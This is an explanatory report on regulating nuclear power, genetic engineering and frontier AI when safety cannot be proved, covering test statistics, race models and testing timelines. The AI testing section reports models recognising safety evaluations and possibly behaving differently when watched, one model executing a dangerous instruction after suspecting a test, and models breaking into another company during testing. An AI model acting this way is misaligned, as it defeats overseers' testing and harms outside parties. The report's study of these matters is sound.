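# Governing technologies that cannot be proved safe when some developers ignore the rules

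## Why some technologies cannot be proved safe, and why some developers do not wait

Nuclear power, genetic engineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each do harm on a very large scale. The worst harms are rare or have never happened, and no affordable amount of testing can rule them out beforehand. Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. Developers and governments disagree about this, and those who require the least evidence can go ahead first. An *irresponsible actor* here is a developer, company or state that goes ahead without the precautions that its peers consider necessary or the law requires, whether from recklessness, error or competitive pressure.

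### The three technologies

A nuclear reactor splits heavy atoms, usually uranium, and turns the heat into electricity. Utilities and state-owned companies run reactors under licence from national agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States. Because the same science can also be used to make bombs, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Its inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

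Genetic engineering, which alters the DNA of living things, began in the early 1970s, when scientists learned to join DNA segments from different organisms. By 2013 they had CRISPR-Cas9, a much more precise editing tool. It also opened the way to heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants. Universities, drug companies and seed companies do most of the work in genetic engineering, and no single body oversees the field. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health issues guidelines for laboratory research, while other agencies handle medicines and crops. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the US research institute RAND, describes the world's rules on human genome editing as fractured.

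Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them with large amounts of compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips. Governments play a small part in development. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) counted 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. Regulation is new. The European Union has passed a general law, the AI Act. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models but cannot block their release. In the United States, public bodies did not yet lead AI governance when Vermeer wrote.

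### What a clean test record can establish

Statisticians can calculate how far a run of successful tests falls short of a guarantee. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that *n* trials without a failure cannot rule out at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* this rate is about 3/*n*.

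Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who reported operations without a single death to apply this "rule of three". A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%. By the same rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number to nearly five million. More trials lower the upper limit on the failure rate, but no finite number brings it to zero.

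Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to tests in which evaluators send a model hostile prompts and score its answers. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, is consistent with a harm rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the figure is 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing the 520-prompt test with no harmful answers. At once in 10,000 the chance is 95%, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from a clean result about harms that rare. For harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, 299 clean prompts keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, so Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. Kaur works at a security company's research laboratory and assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them, but neither fact affects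 the arithmetic, which is standard.

Weinberg (1972), a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, named the general problem in *Science and trans-science*. He called questions of fact "trans-scientific" when people can put them to science but science cannot answer them. His best-known example is the effect of low doses of radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setters accepted at the time, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Weinberg calculated that detecting this rise directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%. The experiment needs so many because mutations also happen without radiation, and the experimenter must pick out a slight excess over that background.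 Halving the effect quadruples the number of mice needed. Weinberg noted that a dose 30 times higher would reduce the 8 billion to about 10 million.

Weinberg's other example was a catastrophic reactor accident. He took an illustrative probability of one in ten million per reactor per year and observed that nobody could check it by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even that experiment would be too short, because by the rule of three, ten million reactor-years without an accident would only put an upper limit of three in ten million on the annual probability. Confirming Weinberg's figure would take thirty million accident-free reactor-years.

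A letter to the journal that published Weinberg's essay, *Science and Trans-Science*, used the same title and objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters to regulators because research may eventually settle how a particular gene behaves, but nobody will fund an experiment that needs 8 billion mice. Weinberg advised settling the scientific part first, by the usual methods of science, and then arguing out the rest in formal hearings with cross-examination. American reactor licensing already worked roughly this way. The licensing board had to find "reasonable assurance" of public health and safety, which required judgement but not proof.

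### Reactors, organisms and models

Counting failures is a slow way to learn about a hazard. The other evidence available to regulators varies greatly among the three technologies.

Engineers understand the physics of a reactor core, and they can test valves, pumps and control rods separately and in large numbers. They then build an accident tree, a diagram of the chains of component failures that would end in disaster, and use it to calculate the probability of an event nobody has seen. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on Bayesian statistics, defends this use of outside knowledge. It argues that when an event has not yet occurred, an estimate that uses all the available information serves later decisions better than a deliberately cautious 95% bound. But as Weinberg pointed out, nobody can prove that the tree includes every way the reactor might fail.

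Living organisms are harder to test safely because they reproduce. The rule of three treats each failure as a single event that does not affect the next trial. But if a modified microbe escapes and spreads, nobody can recall it, so one failure may be permanent. Vermeer records that scientists in the early 1970s feared that modified microorganisms might cause cancer in people. They paused the riskiest experiments until the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on restrictions. Much of the protection since then has come from containment, the physical and biological barriers that keep hazardous organisms from escaping. With containment, regulators do not have to show that every organism is harmless, though the barriers can fail. Containment cannot help with heritable genome editing, where the edited person is the outcome of the trial and some of the results may appear only in that person's children.

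The rule of three requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. AI test prompts often meet neither condition, so AI may not be the easiest of the three technologies to test, even though trials are cheap and a developer could run three million of them. Writers produce test prompts in families from common templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within it, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur also compared two standard test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The sample of queries represents ordinary users, so the gap between test prompts and real attacks remains unknown.

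Better testing methods recover part of the loss. Kaur shows that a skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If a testing campaign breaks nine in ten dangerous models and only one in ten safe ones, then one campaign that fails to break a model is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts that test for a one-in-1,000 harm and reveal none. These rates are illustrative, and measuring the real ones requires a reference model that evaluators already know to be dangerous.

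In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species, and applied it to failures that testers have not thought of. After each test session, their algorithm updates an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The developer may stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The statistical guarantee remains valid under this repeated checking, whereas that of an ordinary confidence interval would not. It requires test tasks drawn from real use, or a correction for the difference, and it covers the frequency of new kinds of failure but not their severity. For a product with a million sessions a day, a threshold of one in 10,000 would permit about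 a hundred sessions daily with kinds of failure that no tester had seen.

Tests can also fail to resemble real use because an AI model might behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, a problem with no counterpart in engineering. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into safety tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect discrimination, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Monitoring a model's own remarks about being tested may not help much. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions of a test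 fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

It is less clear whether models act on this ability. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that runs from chat to the control of robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning expressed a suspicion of being tested, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not explain this gap, because tasks that look contrived may also be ones that models readily refuse. *SayDo* reports no systematic effect of such suspicion on outcomes. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scene was probably a simulated test in which refusal might be correct, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's systems, declined to assess whether a frontier model was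 misaligned because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

### Four kinds of irresponsible actor

Because tests cannot prove a technology safe, two competent developers can see the same tests find no problems and still disagree about whether to go ahead. A developer who goes ahead may be reckless or just mistaken, and a rule that stops one kind of developer may not stop another.

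The *gambler* knows the work is dangerous but proceeds because he expects to get the profit or fame, while other people would suffer most of the damage. Fines, liability and prison can deter him, provided he expects to be caught.

The *sincere optimist* believes the work is safe, so the threat of punishment for an accident has little effect. Such a belief can easily arise. By Kaur's figures, a model with a one-in-1,000 harm rate passes a 520-prompt test more often than not. The danger also grows with the number of developers. If ten of them independently judge a hazardous project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. The remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide, through outside evaluation or a licence required before the work begins.

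The *pressed developer* would rather wait but is in a race, a competition in which the reward for being first is large enough to tempt each competitor to spend less on safety. A rule that binds its rivals at the same time would help, if it comes with some way to check that they obey. More evidence of danger will not help much, because this developer already believes the evidence.

The *outsider* works where the regulator has no authority, in another country or out of sight, so domestic penalties are irrelevant. The remaining options are diplomacy, defence against the consequences, and control points, which are materials, machines, services or permissions that a developer needs and an authority can count or withhold.

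Real cases do not always fit one category. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos. He had broken Chinese regulations and ignored public warnings from other scientists, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. On that record he was a gambler, but he said he wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, and he may well have thought the procedure safe enough. Vermeer adds that other researchers knew of the work and did not stop it. A duty to report such work might have done more to prevent it than a longer prison sentence.

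### How far the comparison holds

Vermeer's study compares four earlier technologies on the characteristics that most affected attempts to govern them.

| Technology | Poses serious risks | Dual use (civil and military) | High barriers to entry | Physical parts that an authority can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
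| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |

The "No" for dual use of genetic engineering describes policy at the time of Asilomar, and Vermeer warns that both the threat and the technology have changed since. The table has no column for AI, and one would be hard to fill in. AI carries risks and has both civil and military uses, but the barriers are high for a company that wants to build a frontier model and low for anyone who downloads a slightly older one. It also runs on physical chips, although the finished product is a file. Vermeer's advice therefore depends on the characteristics of the AI. Nuclear-style international control suits AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, genetic engineering is the closer model. He is most wary of copying the controls on encryption software,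 which the US government tried and failed to stop from spreading.

The nuclear comparison attracts the most criticism. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear programmes have a clear line between peaceful and military use, whereas the same AI system could help a chemist design drugs or a terrorist make a nerve agent. They add that reactors and centrifuges are difficult to move unnoticed, while anyone can copy a published model, and that dozens of private firms are developing AI. They overstate the first point, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, which is one reason the IAEA needs inspectors. Their point about copying is much stronger. But they concede that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are a finite physical input, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute.

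*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics cited in the review also point out that experts disagree more about the risks of AI than about nuclear risks, and that AI develops faster and less predictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are not closely alike. Finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI teaches us something about AI governance, and the early plans for international control of atomic energy show that governments have seriously considered measures that would normally seem extreme.

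Most of these objections concern nuclear weapons and the effort to stop their spread. They are weaker against a comparison with the licensing of power stations, which depends on an identifiable operator, a costly site and an inspector with the right to enter. A company that trains frontier models in its own data centres is an identifiable operator with a costly site, and a law could give inspectors the right to enter. Once somebody publishes the model for anyone to download, there is no longer a single operator to license.

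## Working out how strong the pressure to cut corners is

A developer under competitive pressure drops precautions because a rival might finish first. Whether a rule can relieve that pressure depends on what causes the pressure. Two rivals who are almost level may need a rule that slows them both. If a developer who is years ahead skips precautions, it must have some other reason, because it already has time for them.

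Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have built several small models of such races. The models are useful for working out which facts about a race matter, and whether each one raises or lowers the pressure to cut corners. No regulator can use them to calculate the probability of a real disaster, because nobody knows what values to put into them.

### How a narrow lead reduces safety

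*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow the work, so the team with the highest value of capability minus *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

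Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Or it can undercut the leader. To do that it must lower its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and winning at that level is worth about *s* − *D*. Undercutting therefore pays if

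*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, letting it win would be worth 0.3 to the runner-up, while overtaking it at a safety level of 0.4 would be worth 0.4. If enmity fell to 0.2, the same lead would allow full safety. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. The runner-up loses in every case, so the danger comes entirely from how the leader responds to what the runner-up might do, not from the runner-up's own safety level.

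Setting every firm's payoff from a disaster at zero is a strong assumption. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it means assuming a disaster hits every firm equally. A company that expected other people to suffer most of the damage would value a disaster at more than zero. It would then have more reason to undercut the leader on safety, and the leader would have to give up more safety to stay ahead.

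### More rivals and better information

To find the average risk across many possible races, Armstrong and his co-authors drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, and it lowers the risk in every version of the model. They solved three versions, which differ in what the teams know. For *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

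| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger, so Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers and joint projects. An exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

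The teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team has a reason to cut corners if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or just their own depends on the other parameters. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's, the reverse of the order in the table.

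This is awkward for regulators, who usually want developers to disclose more. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study the same problem for states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and their results are more favourable to disclosure. When states learn one another's capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. They find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, because the highest score wins however small the margin, and this probably explains much of the disagreement. Before ordering developers to publish what their systems can do,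 a regulator should therefore find out how much a lead of a few weeks improves a developer's chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. Armstrong's model leaves this out because it counts only the winner's precautions. But AI developers can do harm before anyone has won. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during safety testing.

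### When the runner-up is the danger

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when states will deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In their model, if the rivals are very hostile and the runner-up is fairly close behind, the runner-up will go beyond threats and cut corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the runner-up catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the runner-up is far behind, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

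In Armstrong's model, by contrast, closing the gap always makes things worse, because the leader gives up safety to stay in front. The two results call for different policies. A government holding back a hostile rival might want the widest possible gap, but if it can only keep the rival slightly behind, it may create the situation in which Stafford and his co-authors expect the rival to gamble. So a regulator has to judge both the size of the gap and how hostile the rivals are.

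Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can partly or wholly defeat its own purpose. Suppose a technology would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if deployed, and no state is willing to deploy it. Researchers reduce the chance to 2%, and a state accepts that risk and deploys it. The actual risk has risen from zero to 2%. Economists call this risk compensation. They find it where competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, so it is not an objection to improving the safety of technologies that developers already sell.

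### Where regulation helps and where it gets in the way

Most people who write about races assume that more regulation means less danger. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to find out when it also leaves the competitors better off. In their model, developers compete in pairs to complete a series of steps and win a large prize. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer skips them and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but with probability *r* a setback wipes out everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so the more successful behaviour spreads.

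When the prize is close and far larger than the income from each step, there are two thresholds to calculate. Two SAFE developers finish together and get half the prize each. Two UNSAFE developers also get half each, but they finish *v* times as fast, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − *r*. Per unit of time, safety is better for both if ½ > (1 − *r*)*v*/2, which gives the first threshold, *r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

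Whether safety spreads is a separate question. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face a SAFE or an UNSAFE rival. If the developer is SAFE, it gets half the prize against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. If it is UNSAFE, it gets the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer gets its prize *v* times sooner, but only with probability 1 − *r*. Being SAFE therefore does better only if ½ > (1 − *r*)3*v*/2, or *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

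If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (*v* = 1.5), the thresholds for the probability of a setback are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, setbacks are frequent enough to make developers careful without any rule. Between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but skipping precautions still spreads, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, the group gains more from speed than it loses from setbacks, so regulation reduces the total benefit. If skipping precautions triples a developer's speed, the thresholds rise to 0.67 and 0.89.

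The results change in a long race, where the prize is distant and developers live mainly on the income from each step. At a setback probability of 0.6, UNSAFE developers take over the short race, but SAFE developers do well in the long race, as do those who start out SAFE and then copy their rival's last move. Copying works better than unconditional safety when regulators rarely detect unsafe work, and worse when they often do. In part of the long race, developers are more careful than is good for the group, and the recommendation there is to encourage risk.

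That recommendation depends on Han and colleagues' measure of welfare, the average payoff of the competitors. They checked that their results hold when a setback also hurts other developers, but a regulator has to count people outside the race. Any harm to those people lowers the level of risk at which safety becomes the better outcome. For example, a one-in-three chance of failure may be acceptable if failure would bankrupt a start-up, but not if it would release a pathogen.

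The same line of work offers a way to avoid overregulation: penalise only developers who promise to be safe and then break the promise. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises simulations in which this approach greatly reduced unsafe work in the middle range without suppressing beneficial risk-taking. Penalties for all unsafe work did suppress some of it. Han prefers the narrower penalties because regulators seldom have enough data on a new technology to know its risk, and so cannot tell which range they are in.

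### Whether rivals could both hold back

The race that worries governments most is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

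If a country's rival is being careful, accelerating raises the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is smaller than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which each is content to be careful as long as the other is. For example, if *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the countries race if *c* is 10 but can stably avoid racing if *c* is 15.

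But careful countries can still end up racing in the coordination game. If a country believes that its rival is accelerating, it expects to bear *c* whatever it does, so *c* no longer affects its choice. Abraham and colleagues conclude that, besides a shared belief in the danger, each country needs some way to check what the other is doing.

They then let the race run over many rounds, with a probability *p* in each that AGI does not arrive. If neither country reacts to what the other has done, being careful is stable when

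((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Here *C* is what a careful country earns per round while its rival is also careful, and *F* is what it would earn by accelerating alone. In the example with a cost of 10, *C* must exceed *F* by more than 2 if AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, but by only about 0.2 if the chance is one in ten. Believing that AGI is imminent therefore makes restraint harder. The condition is still demanding when AGI is less likely to arrive soon, because until it arrives a country must earn more by being careful than by accelerating alone. The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Then, if AGI is far enough off, two careful countries only need to earn more per round than two accelerating ones.

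*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. Economists generally expect investors to wait longer when a mistake would cost more. In this paper's model, a large enough advantage for the winner removes the value of waiting, and competitors then race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In RAND's model, by contrast, a large enough potential harm can always make restraint stable, provided the countries trust each other. The RAND result also assumes that a second country adds no danger by accelerating after the first, which Abraham and her co-authors list among the model's limitations. If it did add danger, and its own share of the extra harm exceeded 12 in the example, it would do better to stay careful even against a racing rival.

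### Whether the winner takes all

All of these models need an estimate of how much better it is to win than to come second, and some critics think that people who describe AI as a race exaggerate this advantage. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the claim that the pace of AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of getting to AGI first, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. They say racing is not in a government's interest once it counts the added risks and the alternatives.

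The RAND study acknowledges that a country that follows may be able to learn from the leader's work at lower cost, and that if this advantage were large enough, neither side would want to hurry. It also cites evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models while China tries to spread them through its economy. If so, the two countries are partly pursuing different goals.

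If the critics are right, *A* − *B* is small, enmity is low, and most of the pressure in these models goes away. But nobody has measured *A* − *B*, and developers act on their beliefs about it. A company that wrongly thinks the winner takes everything will cut the same corners as one that is right. The critics' argument is therefore most useful for persuading developers and governments that the winner does not take everything, and it gives a regulator little reason to assume that the pressure is absent.

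### The Trinity test

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, shows how one project under time pressure treated two different dangers. In 1942 scientists worried that an atomic bomb might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth, a risk they could not test and had to calculate.

Accounts of the calculated risk of igniting the atmosphere differ. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. The historian James Hershberg, in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, puts the odds at three in ten million. The physicist Hans Bethe told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller,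 Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had been completely certain it would not happen. A 1946 Los Alamos report supports Bethe, concluding that a chain reaction in air was impossible even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Compton's figure, which Buck published fourteen years after the test, is weak evidence that anyone set a numerical limit beforehand.

The scientists took fallout less seriously, though they did prepare for it. The official history, OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, calls the test the most significant safety hazard of the Manhattan Project and notes that planners chose a flat desert site. According to the National Security Archive, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, approved a radiation threshold for evacuating residents only six days before the test. Monitoring focused on external radiation rather than on radioactive material that people might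 inhale or swallow. An army detachment stood ready to evacuate several hundred people, and officials had prepared a press release that would have blamed gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump.

Fire in the atmosphere would have killed the scientists along with everyone else, whereas fallout threatened mainly people living nearby. This fits the objection to Armstrong's model that developers take less care when other people bear the damage, but it is only one case, and the danger of atmospheric fire was also easier to settle by calculation. The timing fits the race models less well. Germany, whose bomb the project's founders had feared, had surrendered in May, and Armstrong's formula predicts full safety when no competitor is close behind. The remaining pressure came from the war with Japan, and a regulator who measured only the gap between competitors would have missed it.

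### How much time testers get

Competition should reduce the time AI developers spend on safety testing, and there is some evidence that it has. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had days to evaluate one model, o3, compared with six months for the earlier GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, said it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and that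 more effort would probably have revealed higher performance.

The figures of six months and a few days may not be comparable, since the first seems to cover all the testing of a model and the second only the time particular testers had. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected more precise dates for outside testers from METR and from the technical reports developers publish with their models. The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from METR.

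| Model | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About one week for most of the work |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks from first access to release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | One week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days |

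These figures show no steady decline. Outside testing may even have become more regular, because *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* notes that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in early 2023 and then seemed to lose its special access. The figures also cover different organisations doing different tests, and a developer that releases many small updates may need less time for each. They exclude the time a company's own staff had for testing, which was a large part of the Financial Times story.

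Days are a poor measure of testing, because the amount of testing that fits into a day varies. Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with a cap on its use. Thorough tests were also consuming more and more compute. The evidence supports the claim that some AI developers have hurried their testing, and people who were there blamed competition. That evidence is not enough to give a precise figure for the industry or to show how much of the change competition caused.

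### Signs a regulator can observe

A regulator can estimate some of the quantities in the models from outside. The lead is roughly the time it takes a second developer to match the leader's results on the same tests. The value of winning is harder to judge, but customers who move to each newly released model and then stay are a sign that it is high. A regulator can find the speed advantage in Han's model by asking what share of the schedule goes on precautions. If precautions take a third of the schedule, skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast.

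Other signs of pressure have to come from developers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for them to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release. It treats a few hours or days as a sign of haste. According to miclchen's dates, METR delivered its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch. The quality of testers' access matters as well as its length. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that some outside testers could use OpenAI's models with the safety filters switched off. It puts the longest continuous access at two to three weeks.

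*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that developers publish two durations for every new generation of frontier AI: the time from the start of training until the system is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents were agreed in advance. If build times keep shrinking and reviews do not speed up, the pressure to release before the review is finished will grow. Under the proposal, the comparison serves only as a warning, because checking a system is not inherently quicker than building it, and a review finished on time can still be wrong. The decision to pause depends on whether the review is complete. Requiring only the leading developer to wait would put it at a disadvantage, so the proposed obligation would be part of a contract that also binds its competitors.

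These signs call for different remedies. If several developers are close together and all of them are shortening their reviews, a rule that binds them equally addresses the cause. If a developer with a long lead shortens its reviews, overconfidence or a deadline of its own is a more likely cause, and an outside review is a better remedy. A regulator can publish testing times without revealing much about who is ahead. It should be more careful with a detailed ranking of capabilities, because in a decisive race two close rivals could learn from it that a small cut in safety would be enough to win.

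## Deciding how safe is safe enough

A regulator who cannot demand proof of safety still has to tell developers when they may go ahead. If the regulator is vague, the developer who interprets the answer most loosely gains time on the others. A requirement placed on the wrong company can even make it profitable for another company to take less care.

### Adequate protection

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), may license a reactor only if it finds that the plant will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Licensing boards look for "reasonable assurance" of this protection, which an NRC letter describes as the agency's one mission. Neither phrase has a numerical definition. The NRC writes detailed technical rules and presumes that a plant following them is safe enough, unless new evidence suggests otherwise.

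The phrase "adequate protection" matters most when safety costs money. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, so an operator cannot avoid those requirements by saying it cannot afford them. If the NRC wants an existing plant to go beyond that level, it generally has to show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and would be worth the expense. But the NRC itself decides what level of protection is adequate.

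Many of the technical rules apply a principle called defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in case one fails. In a nuclear reactor, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the vessel. Backup systems cool the fuel if the main ones stop. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But if a single event disables all three once in every 10,000 times, the combined failure rate is about a hundred times higher. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

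### What the nuclear safety goals permit

According to an NRC policy paper, the agency set two numerical goals in 1986 for the risk it was willing to accept. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. The NRC assumed that about five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the first goal works out to a risk of five in ten million a year. The NRC chose 0.1% although many people in the industry had asked for 1%. The policy paper adds that the goals were never a regulation, but they shaped the guidelines the NRC uses to decide whether existing plants need changes.

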